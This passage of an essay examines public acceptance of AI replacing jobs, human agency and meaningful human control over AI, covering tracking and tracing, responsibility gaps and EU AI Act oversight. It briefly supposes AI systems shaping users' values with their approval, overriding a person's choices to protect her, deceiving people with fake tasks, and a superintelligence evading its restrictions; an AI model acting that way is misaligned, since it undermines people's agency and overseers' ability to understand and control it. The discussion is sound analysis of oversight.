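| Judges and officers who hear administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

In 28 per cent of occupations, the public came to support AI only in the second round, when it was better and cheaper. Because Friis and Riley changed quality and price together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The 12 per cent are the best evidence so far of objections that persist. About 30 per cent of occupations fall in between, where the public didn't support even a superior AI but wasn't repelled by the idea. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives nuclear reactor operators and bakers as examples of this ambivalence.

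Some of the persistent objections may still be doubts about performance. A respondent told to imagine an AI that exceeds human therapists may instead picture a cold machine with good statistics, and reject that. The respondents also had little at stake, because Friis and Riley didn't ask them about automating their own occupations. Riley suspects that they may be less comfortable once automation happens.

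In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that US workers were positive about automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks they currently perform, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. Wheeler and colleagues report that, in the same research, workers wanted more human involvement in nearly half of the tasks than experts thought technically necessary.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their view wouldn't change even if AI proved beneficial. That is evidence of moral conviction rather than doubt about AI's benefits, though people aren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 people in the United States about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities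 predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Two of them, risk and benefit, are largely about performance. Better performance wouldn't necessarily change how people see the other three, which were dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability.

### Why a survey can't settle what to keep

A judgement can be that predictable and still be wrong. When in vitro fertilisation was new, many people predictably opposed it because they thought it unnatural, but that was a poor reason to deny couples children. Accountability is a much better reason to want a human to perform a function. A survey can find that people care about both naturalness and accountability without showing which of them deserves any weight.

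People's answers also depend on how researchers describe the task. A paper summarised in National Affairs' *great work* reports that participants who earned money for good performance strongly preferred human help to AI help, even when the AI had been shown to do better. Describing the task differently reduced this aversion. A preference that weakens when the task is reworded would be an odd basis for a permanent allocation of functions.

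Public preferences can also be unfair. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing public resistance to AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. A government that used such a survey to decide which jobs to reserve for humans would protect these workers more than others, whether or not there was a good reason to keep their work human.

How much a survey can establish depends on the function. A survey is good evidence about concerts, because the audience's preference is the whole reason to have a human singer, though ticket sales would be better evidence. For criminal trials, it shows what the public will tolerate, which a legislature has to know, but not whether keeping human judges justifies 180 wrongful convictions. Even for self-government, a poll isn't enough, because people who tell a researcher they would accept rule by a machine haven't voted for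 it. A hospital would still have to ask each patient even if 99 per cent of people said they would let an AI decide about their operations.

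## Human agency when no human effort is needed

A hospital that asks before it operates protects a patient's agency over her own body. Human agency is people's capacity to form aims, act on them and make a difference to what happens, and refusing an operation is a small part of it. Suppose a woman wants the river in her town to be clean enough to swim in. Her agency has four parts:

- choosing her aims, which means settling for herself that a clean river is worth wanting;
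- acting effectively on them, so that the river becomes clean because she wanted it to;
- achieving something by her own skill, for instance by tracing the pollution to its source;
- sharing in the direction of her society, here by helping the town decide whether the river is for swimmers or barges.

If a perfect and well-meaning AI did everything, a person could act far more effectively, since she would only have to ask. She would lose the achievements that depended on somebody needing her work, but she would keep at least some others. Whether she still chose her own aims and had a say in her town's decisions would depend on how the AI treated her, which its skill doesn't determine.

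### Choosing one's aims

If an AI did all the work and people no longer needed wages, they could have more freedom to choose what they do. Someone who needs wages has to pick her aims partly from what employers will pay for. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, takes up the philosopher Brian O'Connor's argument that idle people can be more autonomous than busy ones. People who have to earn a living conform to the demands of clients and bosses, and anyone who controls their money or status can easily manipulate them.

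The danger is that the AI might make people's choices for them. The philosophers Price and Vold argue that powerful machines will have to be morally better than people to be safe, because people treat each other so badly. But such machines would probably discourage some of the lapses people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. They might do it so well that nobody noticed the limits, and Price and Vold ask whether we want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when countries abolished slavery.

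An AI running the zoo could control what people do or what they want. A law against slavery stops a man from owning people, but he can still want to, say so, and campaign to change the law. If an AI arranged everything he read and everyone he met so that the wish never occurred to him, it would be choosing his aims. Even if both prevented the same wrongs, only the law seems compatible with his agency. So an AI that restrained people openly, and only from harming others, could leave them free to choose their aims.

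The effect of good advice on agency is harder to judge. If an AI were always right about which career or husband would make a woman happy, she would be foolish to ignore it, but after thirty years she might have a happy life that she hardly chose. People already follow the advice of wise friends without giving up control of their lives. But friends are sometimes wrong, so people have to keep asking whether the advice suits them. They might lose that habit with an adviser that never made a mistake.

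Current AI provides some evidence about this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that users might end up with distorted beliefs, borrowed value judgements, or actions that didn't fit their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about their relationships or how to live. Users also tended to rate conversations with these signs more favourably than others.

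That rate is low, but across hundreds of millions of conversations it would still affect many people. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they mostly couldn't tell what users went on to believe or do. The favourable ratings are more worrying, because if people like being told what to want, an AI that only tried to please them would take over their aims with their approval. A well-meaning AI would sometimes have to withhold its opinion.

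### Acting effectively

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. A user would be certain that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Philosophers often use this thought experiment to test what people want besides pleasant feelings. Nozick thought that we wouldn't plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. He suggested that we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we had, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

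An AI that does everything produces real results, unlike Nozick's experience machine, which only simulates them. If the AI cleans a river, the river is actually clean and people can swim in it. When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, his main complaint was that the user's life would have no connection to reality, which doesn't apply here. But people who wanted to help clean the river, or to be the sort of person who does, might still feel cheated.

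He also described a "result machine", which is much closer to the hypothetical because it produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. He found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and thought that perhaps we want to live them ourselves, but he didn't argue for this in detail. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that the passage may work like a Rorschach test, since readers apparently find different arguments in it. At most, the passage shows that people value doing things, not how much they value it. Someone who would never enter the tank might still be very glad if a result machine cured her child.

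A result machine can make its users more effective only if it waits for their requests. If the AI cleans the river because the woman asked it to, she has changed her town more than most mayors do. But if the AI had noticed that people like swimming and was already going to clean the river, her request made no difference. An AI that met every want before anybody expressed it would leave people comfortable but without influence.

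Waiting to be asked can also do harm, because a man with an undetected tumour can't ask for treatment. The AI should probably act unasked when somebody is in danger, or at least warn them, and otherwise let people decide what they want done. Requests will also conflict. If the barge owners want a deeper channel, the woman can't simply have her way, however powerful the AI is.

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher uses the car to show how a machine can first add to people's agency and then reduce it. An ordinary car lets a driver travel further than she could walk, while a car without a steering wheel leaves her no part in the driving. But a passenger still decides where to go, and a blind man who could never drive can now go there alone. Danaher accepts that losing agency in one area can increase it overall, but he worries that machines will take over all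 the main areas at once.

### Achieving something by one's own skill

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, people have no jobs, but they still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn. Under deep redundancy, tiny machines in the body could keep them fit without exercise, so even their spare-time efforts serve no practical purpose. Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the more superficial problem. According to *Book Review*, an essay on his book, most earlier utopias still had sickness and scarcity and just handled them better.

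The loss of achievement may begin well before that. Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) uses his case to introduce a theory of achievement. Something is more of an achievement if the result is valuable, if the person played a significant part in it and wasn't merely lucky, if it took her effort or time, and if she did it voluntarily. Becoming rich by winning the lottery, for example, is not an achievement because it depends on luck.

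Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can reduce the value of what people do, their part in producing it and the effort it takes, all at once, even for workers who keep their jobs. If robots build the cars, people who repair the robots are a bit like a band's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't play. Workers who carry out a machine's plans have no chance to be creative. People who design the machines have a stronger claim to the achievement, but AlphaGo's designers didn't work out its winning moves. An AI that did everything would leave people none of these roles.

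This loss is smaller than it looks if present jobs are a poor source of achievement. Danaher and Nyholm describe warehouse workers who collect goods along a route an algorithm has planned and dare not depart from it. Automating that job takes away a wage but hardly any achievement. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher claims that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate. That is a strong claim to make about people who say they like their jobs. His more modest point, that they might do better still if they were free to do something else, is easier to accept.

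People might play games. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* that people in a perfect technological utopia would do nothing else. He defined playing a game as pursuing an arbitrary goal while willingly accepting rules that make it harder to reach. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Because the difficulty comes from rules the players choose to accept, it remains even if a machine can do everything.

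Danaher defends a life of games, with plenty of time for friends and family. The games must serve no higher purpose, but he thinks the players' skill and friendships are real even though the games are trivial. Carpenters could also make tables for the love of it, without a market that rewards them for working quickly and badly. He grants that people would leave scientific discovery and the relief of suffering to machines, and thinks they might even have a duty to stand aside if their efforts got in the way.

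People in utopia wouldn't have to spend their time playing games. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) calls the claim that game-playing would be inevitable there obviously false, but considers it defensible to claim that it would be possible. The weaker claim is enough for this argument, because if people could achieve things in games, an AI that did everything wouldn't have abolished achievement, however many people chose not to play.

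### The climber and the researcher

Games pose a problem for the theory of achievement. Danaher and Nyholm accept other philosophers' principle that people can't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. The difficulty in games is arbitrary, so it may seem that nobody could achieve anything by playing them.

A climber six hours below a summit can sensibly ignore a waiting helicopter that could fly her there in ten minutes, because she wants to climb the mountain, not just be at the top. The difficulty is part of her aim. Carrying a piano would make the climb harder but not obviously better, unless she also wanted the challenge of carrying one. A doctor who climbed to reach an injured hiker while the same helicopter waited would deserve blame, because his aim was to reach the hiker.

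So the principle condemns difficulty only when it gets in the way of an aim, not when it is part of the aim. The climber's achievement therefore survives as long as she doesn't take the helicopter. But if the helicopter hovers beside her, ready to catch her if she slips, she climbs just as skilfully without risking anything, and some climbers would say that courage was half the point. She might ask for the helicopter to stay in the valley. If a well-meaning AI refused in order to protect her, it would be deciding which achievements she was allowed to have.

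Suppose a mathematician has spent four years trying to prove a theorem, and the AI already has a proof that it will show to anyone who asks. If she wants to understand why the theorem is true, the AI can help her get there sooner. If she wants to find a proof herself, she can refuse to look, as people do with crossword answers. But she may also have wanted to discover something that nobody could otherwise have known and give it to other people. The AI has made that impossible, even if she never looks at its proof.

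A mathematician might console herself that no human has read the AI's proof, so she could still be the first person to know it. That would be a real distinction, a little like being the first person to stand on a mountain that a drone has already photographed. But it wouldn't add to what people can find out, because anyone could have asked the AI for the proof. Her work has become much more like climbing, and she may reasonably have chosen mathematics because it was different.

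If she were looking for a cancer drug instead, she would have the same duty to delegate as a hospital that could use a safer AI surgeon. So when a button can do something better than people can, the activity keeps the worth it has for its own sake but loses the worth that came from somebody needing the result. Most of the work people are proudest of has both kinds of worth. A doctor may love diagnosis as a puzzle, but few doctors would be satisfied if no patient needed the answer.

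How much people would mind may depend on what they grew up hoping for. Lee had set out to be the best at Go, and a machine made that impossible. A child who learns the game today knows that programs play it better, and she can aim to be the best human player or just to beat her sister. Later generations might feel the loss less, but that wouldn't prove they had lost nothing, since people who have never been free may not miss freedom either.

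### Needing to be needed

*Amputation of Destiny*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that games aren't enough. It discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels where people live for about four hundred years in health and comfort while superintelligent Minds run everything. Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people deal with that urge by helping less advanced civilisations.

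Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing because the Minds could help better and faster. He also doesn't think that preventing suffering can give life a lasting meaning, because the victims eventually run out. He argues that a good enough life needs no justification from good works, and that the Culture ought to change life there if it isn't good enough. He complains that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives, and that the Minds have become the main characters in the story. He would rather keep superintelligent beings away from where humans live, or let humans gradually grow into Minds themselves, than give people small roles that a Mind could perform almost instantly.

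His objection to fake usefulness seems right. If the town council let the woman sample the river every morning and then threw the samples away, she would be humiliated to find out. An AI that invented jobs to cheer people up would have to deceive them or hope they didn't think about it.

Yudkowsky's point about main characters is less persuasive. Nearly everyone now alive is a minor character in the history of the species, and a farmer in Peru doesn't usually feel that her life is pointless because physicists understand the universe better than she does. She may feel useful because her children and neighbours need her. An AI would threaten that by meeting their needs, but it couldn't be their mother or their old friend. People could go on needing each other in these ways even if nobody needed them to grow food. Yudkowsky could reply that such needs are too few to fill everyone's life, and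 he may be right about people without close family or friends.

Readers of the essay also objected that human beings need the Minds to protect them from people who seek power and glory by force. If that is true, removing the Minds would restore some of the drama of human life by bringing back some wars.

### Sharing in the direction of a society

The Culture also illustrates how people could choose their own bodies, drugs and hobbies and still have little or no say in where their society is heading. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* presents the Culture as a liberal utopia that the Minds govern. A forum post, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, argues that the founding Minds' values must have been locked in from the beginning. These are readings of fiction, so they aren't evidence of what real AI systems will do.

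People don't need to be good at governing to have a share in that direction. In an election, a brilliant voter's ballot counts the same as a confused one's. A capable AI could make that share more valuable by explaining what each policy would do and giving people time to think about it. Danaher hopes that people freed from work would take more part in politics, somewhat as the leisured classes did in Greece and Rome. Those classes relied on slaves, so the comparison is more attractive when machines do the work instead.

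Danaher was much gloomier in his earlier paper, which describes an official whose algorithm recommends denying someone welfare because the claim may be fraudulent. If the official doesn't understand the recommendation and can't question it, he is little more than a rubber stamp. A better AI could explain its recommendation, but the official would then have even less reason to doubt its facts. As with the safety standard for air traffic, he and the voters could still decide what to aim for, in this case how many honest claimants they are willing to turn away to catch one cheat.

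The life of games wouldn't preserve people's political influence. Danaher asks people to retreat from practical goals such as reducing inequality, which is a large part of politics. Two million citizens could be superb chess players and excellent carpenters and still have no influence over their country. An individual voter wouldn't notice much difference, since one vote rarely decides anything now. The loss would be collective, so people could easily overlook it.

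### Whether people would use the freedom

People may give up their agency even if an AI leaves them all four parts of it. Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, to whom good or bad things merely happen. Everyone is both, but he thinks people can become more like one or the other, and compares agency to a muscle that weakens without use. He expects machines to take over work, then public decisions, then much of private life, as people let devices tell them whom to date and when to exercise. People would end up passively receiving benefits, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who ride around a spaceship in motorised chairs while robots look after them.

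A loss of human agency would matter even if everyone were content, because liberal societies justify people's rights partly by their ability to run their own lives. But Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher has to show that people will rely too heavily on AI for motivation and personal decisions, not just that they will be tempted to. Most people who own a television don't watch it all day, although some do.

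In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell adds a reason to worry about later generations. Every generation has had to put enormous effort into teaching the next what it knows, because otherwise the knowledge that keeps civilisation going would have died. Once machines can hold that knowledge and run things, people lose the practical reason to spend twenty years learning. Russell calls the result enfeeblement, and thinks the remedy is probably cultural rather than technical, because people would have to go on wanting to be capable.

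Having an AI do everything affects every part of agency. Somebody who has never learned how a river works can ask the AI to clean it, but she can't trace the pollution herself and will find it hard to argue with the barge owners. A parent who always ties a child's shoelaces means well and saves time, but the child doesn't learn to tie them. An AI that cared about people's agency would sometimes have to refuse to help, or help by teaching. But adults aren't children, and an AI that withheld a cure to build somebody's character would be monstrous. Letting people ask for lessons instead of answers would be safer, though those who most need the lessons may be the least likely to ask.

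Basic-income experiments give the optimists some evidence. Danaher reports that people who received money without having to work for it generally didn't become idle and often invested in themselves and their families. But the payments were mostly modest or temporary, and other people still needed the participants' work. Danaher acknowledges that nobody can yet test how people would live if their work weren't needed.

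Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants, some of whom did a professional writing or planning task with a generative AI model and then a different task alone. The model improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. When these participants switched to working alone, they felt more in control, but also less interested and more bored.

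We would expect the greater sense of control if the AI had been directing part of the work. The boredom suggests that people may not welcome regaining that control. The researchers chose the tasks, which were short, so the results are weak evidence about a garden or a novel that somebody cares about, and no evidence about how people would feel after ten years. The participants also had to finish the work themselves, whereas an AI that did everything would leave them free to choose something else to do.

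### Wellbeing after the loss of work or control

People often say that paid work gives them meaning as well as an income, but *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) warns that they use "meaning" inconsistently. It may refer to a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment or direction. Unemployed people are on average less happy than people with jobs, but this doesn't show that they miss any of these, because they have also lost their wages and often their standing with other people.

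In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues tested whether work benefits people beyond the wages it provides. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without working, and the third got neither. Paid work raised psychological wellbeing substantially more than the money alone did. When the researchers offered the workers more work without pay, 66 per cent were willing to do it.

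This experiment with refugees is strong evidence that work can benefit people apart from the income, even when they are poor. But it only partly applies to a world where an AI could do everything. The refugees lived in camps where they had little else to do and little control over their lives, so a job may have helped by filling empty days. People with money, freedom and a choice of clubs might fill their days without a job. The experiment also did not test whether work still helps people who know that a machine could do it instantly.

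Status seems to explain some of the harm as well. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed people in Germany over many years and found that the long-term unemployed became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. The economists think this is because society expects unemployed people to have a job but doesn't expect it of pensioners. If no one had a job, nobody would fall short of that expectation, and this part of the misery of unemployment might largely disappear. But people would probably find some other way to look down on each other, and it would return.

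Losing control may be worse than losing work. Rodin and Langer (1977) followed up an experiment in an American nursing home. Staff had encouraged residents on one floor to make their own decisions and had given each a plant to look after. Residents on another floor also had plants, but staff watered them and stressed that they would take care of the residents. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9 times in 100, and the two floors may have differed in other ways, so the deaths are weak evidence that having control helped.

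The case still closely resembles the hypothetical, because the staff on both floors meant well and the residents' income and status were secure. An AI that did everything could follow either floor's approach, by watering every plant perfectly itself or by leaving some to people who would occasionally let one die.

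## What meaningful human control requires

If an AI did all the work, people could no longer control things by doing them, as a nursing-home resident does when she waters her own plant. They could only exercise control the way the home's director does, by setting rules for those who do the work and choosing who they are. The director has more control than the resident because she hires the staff and sets their rules, even though she doesn't water any plants herself.

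Engineers say a person is "in the loop" when a system can't act until she does something. Suppose an AI directs all the aircraft over a region and sends 300 instructions an hour, and a human supervisor has to approve each one. She has 12 seconds per instruction. If she approves them all without checking, she isn't in charge even though she is in the loop. A minister who sets the safety standard and can withdraw the system's licence is outside the loop, yet he may have much more control over what happens to the passengers.

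The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that including a person in the system's operation isn't enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to change what matters. Even someone who can change it may not understand what the system can do. Criminal courts also usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity to hold someone responsible, so an official who decides in advance who will take the blame may be acting unfairly, and the case may fail in court.

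### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to rescue someone, although he knows he should, isn't responding to reasons. A woman acting under brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they aren't hers. If a machine is part of the process by which people act, the theory yields two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

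- **Tracking.** The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate people from the result.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

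A system can behave well without satisfying tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without fail, by looking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They therefore ask what a system would do if the facts, or people's reasons, were different. Suppose an AI keeps night flights away from a hospital, as the public wants, but only because the winds are better elsewhere. It would send flights over the hospital if the winds changed, so it isn't tracking the public's reason.

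The relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than to the supervisor, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage can have meaningful control over it, and is to blame for what it does. The condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. If airlines want shorter delays and residents want quiet nights, people can agree that the AI should track human reasons and still disagree about whether it does.

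Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that his equipment will let him do his duty in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible.

The same person has to satisfy both halves of tracing. Programmers might know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but no one person is in a position both to see the danger and to feel obliged to act on it.

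### When tracking succeeds and tracing fails

A superintelligence might meet the tracking condition better than any human operator. A human controller gets tired, forgets the noise rules when he is busy and may favour a pilot he knows. The AI could apply every relevant reason to every turn, but the condition also requires that people be able to verify that it did.

Tracing could fail at the same time, if nobody understood what the AI could do or what effects it might have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that such a system isn't under meaningful human control, however intelligent and responsive to reasons it may be. They compare it to a person acting under brainwashing, who follows somebody else's reasons. That comparison doesn't quite fit an AI that follows the public's own reasons. The public would be more like a child king who doesn't understand his kingdom well enough to govern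 it, even though his regent carries out all his wishes.

People can have meaningful control of a system without operating it. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law, how well it resists tampering and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

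The minister could likewise control aircraft he never sees, as long as he understands what he has authorised. He doesn't need to know how the AI chooses each turn, any more than a pilot needs to know how to build an engine. But he probably needs to know what the AI can affect, how badly things could go wrong, and what would happen if it stopped.

A minister could know this about a superintelligent AI that can only send instructions to aircraft, if separate equipment blocks any instruction that would bring two aircraft too close together. He could hardly know it if he told the same AI to improve transport and gave it money, lawyers and access to the press. Tracing therefore depends heavily on how much the AI can affect, and perhaps less on how intelligent it is. But a superintelligence might get around its restrictions, and then the minister's understanding would be wrong.

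Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing matters even if the AI follows people's reasons perfectly, because it ensures that somebody is always able and willing to prevent harm. That reason is about performance, so it no longer holds if the AI prevents harm better than people do. Two other reasons seem to last. People who are injured are owed an answer, and people who have no idea what they authorised can hardly claim to have chosen it.

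### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. Their examples are automated cars and AI-based hiring, but the properties also apply to air traffic.

| Property | What it requires | In air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Designers say where the system can operate and where it ought to, and keep it within those limits | The AI may delay flights, but may not favour passengers it considers more important |
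| Compatible representations | People and the AI have matching models of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control | The supervisor never assumes the AI is handling an aircraft that it has handed to her |
| Ability and authority | The people responsible have the skill, time, tools and permission to intervene | A warning reaches the supervisor early enough for her to use it |
| Links to responsible people | Records connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who knew they were answerable | An inquiry can find out who set the minimum distance between aircraft, and why |

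Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks even one of these four properties isn't under meaningful human control. A system could have all four and still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation, so people can use the list to find what a design is missing but not to confirm that it is adequate.

The requirement for links to responsible people is stricter than the original tracing condition. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system must know at the time that they are answerable for it. Investigators must also be able to trace any result back to the decisions behind it, which is difficult when hundreds of people and several interacting machines have contributed.

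Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and can't measure everything they value. They want humans to decide when the system should step outside its limits. A superintelligent AI might judge such exceptions better, for instance when a plane carrying a dying passenger needs to break the noise rules. If people should still decide, it must be because the decision belongs to them.

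### Ability, authority and responsibility

The requirement for ability and authority draws on an ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from the human factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his co-authors:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People shouldn't have authority to do what they aren't able to do, because they may do it badly. Ability here includes skill, enough time and the right equipment. People also shouldn't bear responsibility for what they had no authority to change, because that is unfair. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later related ability, authority and responsibility to meaningful human control in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

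Suppose the air traffic supervisor needs two minutes to check an instruction properly. She has authority to cancel any of the 300 instructions the AI sends each hour, but she can check only 30. Her authority exceeds her ability even for those 30, because when she and a far more able AI disagree about a turn, the AI is usually right. Cancelling the turn would probably make a collision more likely.

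Her employer might respond by taking away her power to cancel turns. Her authority would then no longer exceed her ability. But if the law still held her responsible for every collision, her responsibility would exceed her authority, since she would be blamed for turns she couldn't stop. To satisfy the whole ordering, the law would have to reduce her responsibility too, perhaps to reporting faults and closing the airspace when the rules require it.

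Designers sometimes knowingly give people more authority than they are able to use. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, a car could take control in an emergency when the driver would react too slowly. The driver could still override it because the law at the time required that, though the engineers recognised that this authority exceeded the driver's ability.

The ordering seems to cause a problem if only humans can bear responsibility, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe. As the AI takes over more of the work, the supervisor's fair share of responsibility shrinks. The AI can't take the share she gives up, so that share has to go to other people or to nobody.

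A minister who licenses an AI to steer aircraft can fairly take some responsibility for what it does. The AI's being far better at steering than he is doesn't make him unfit to license it, because licensing takes a different ability. He would be unfit if he couldn't tell a safe system from a dangerous one, even with expert help.

### Gaps and crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. If the maker can't predict what the machine will do and the operator can't control it, neither seems to deserve blame for the result. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself, and rejected all three. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

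Less dramatic systems raise a related legal difficulty. Chiappetta and Mahari point out that developers may lack the state of mind that a law requires for fault, while users may be too far removed from the decision. In their view, responsibility in such cases is spread so thinly among developers, deployers and users that nobody has enough of it to be liable, and it doesn't pass to the AI either.

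A company could appear to close the gap by assigning a person to supervise the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

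The supervisor with 12 seconds per instruction is in this position. After a collision, the records would show that she approved the fatal turn, and investigators might look no further. This is arguably worse than a responsibility gap, because people can see when nobody is answerable, whereas a scapegoat makes the system look accountable. A rule that only requires a human in the loop could therefore protect companies by shifting blame to their most junior staff.

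Danaher argued in 2022 that we should welcome some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. Suppose two airliners are nearly out of fuel and only one can reach the runway in time. A controller who chose between them might feel guilty for the rest of his life, even if he chose as well as anyone could. Letting a machine choose could spare people that guilt.

This is persuasive for choices that are tragic, and Danaher doesn't claim that all gaps are good. If the airliners were short of fuel because their owners had cut the reserves to save money, the owners should answer for it. Companies would also have a strong motive to describe negligence as tragedy. Even when the choice is tragic, somebody decided to leave it to the AI and can be asked to defend that policy. Defending it is much easier to bear than having picked the passengers who died.

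### Whether only humans can be responsible

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state that responsibility is a human-only quality but offer little argument for it. Current law can't hold an AI responsible, but legislatures could change that. They already let companies, which aren't human, own property and pay damages.

People injured in an accident may want an explanation, compensation, a change that prevents it from happening again, or someone to blame. A superintelligent AI could probably explain the accident better than any engineer and correct its own behaviour overnight. If the law allowed, it could hold insurance and pay compensation. It would be harder to blame. Sparrow doubted that anyone could properly punish a machine, because it couldn't suffer. An AI might fully understand why the victims' families were angry but feel no guilt, and its apology might then mean little to them.

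Nobody has shown that an AI could never feel guilt, so the claim that only humans can be responsible may turn out to be false. But an AI that could bear responsibility wouldn't put people back in control, just as we can hold a foreign government responsible for an invasion without having any control over it. Such an AI might close the responsibility gap, but tracing would still fail if no human understood what the AI could do.

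If developers are responsible, compensation is the easy part. Suppose the AI has one fatal collision in every 100 million flights, and each collision costs $500 million in damages. A charge of $5 per flight would cover the damages on average, and victims' families wouldn't need to prove that anyone was at fault.

Moral responsibility is less simple. A developer who releases an AI she can't predict is a little like the drunk driver, since she chose to create a situation she couldn't control. That makes Matthias's gap smaller than it appears. But the comparison fails if releasing the AI was the right decision. If it prevents far more collisions than it causes, she may have had a duty to release it. She would then owe the victims' families an explanation and money, but they couldn't fairly say she should have kept it switched off.

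Tracing requires one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility. An institution can pay compensation and apologise, but its knowledge is spread among many employees. An air traffic company could appoint an executive to learn the AI's limits, give her the power to suspend it, and make her publicly answerable for how she uses that power. She would need enough time and independent advice to do the job. Otherwise, she would just take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

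The ordering also means that if one developer must answer for every flight, it can fairly demand authority over how airports and airlines use its AI. People who want to make developers fully responsible may not want to give them that much power over air travel.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The European Union has written human oversight into law in Article 14 of its AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

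- understand its capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

An extra rule applies to AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

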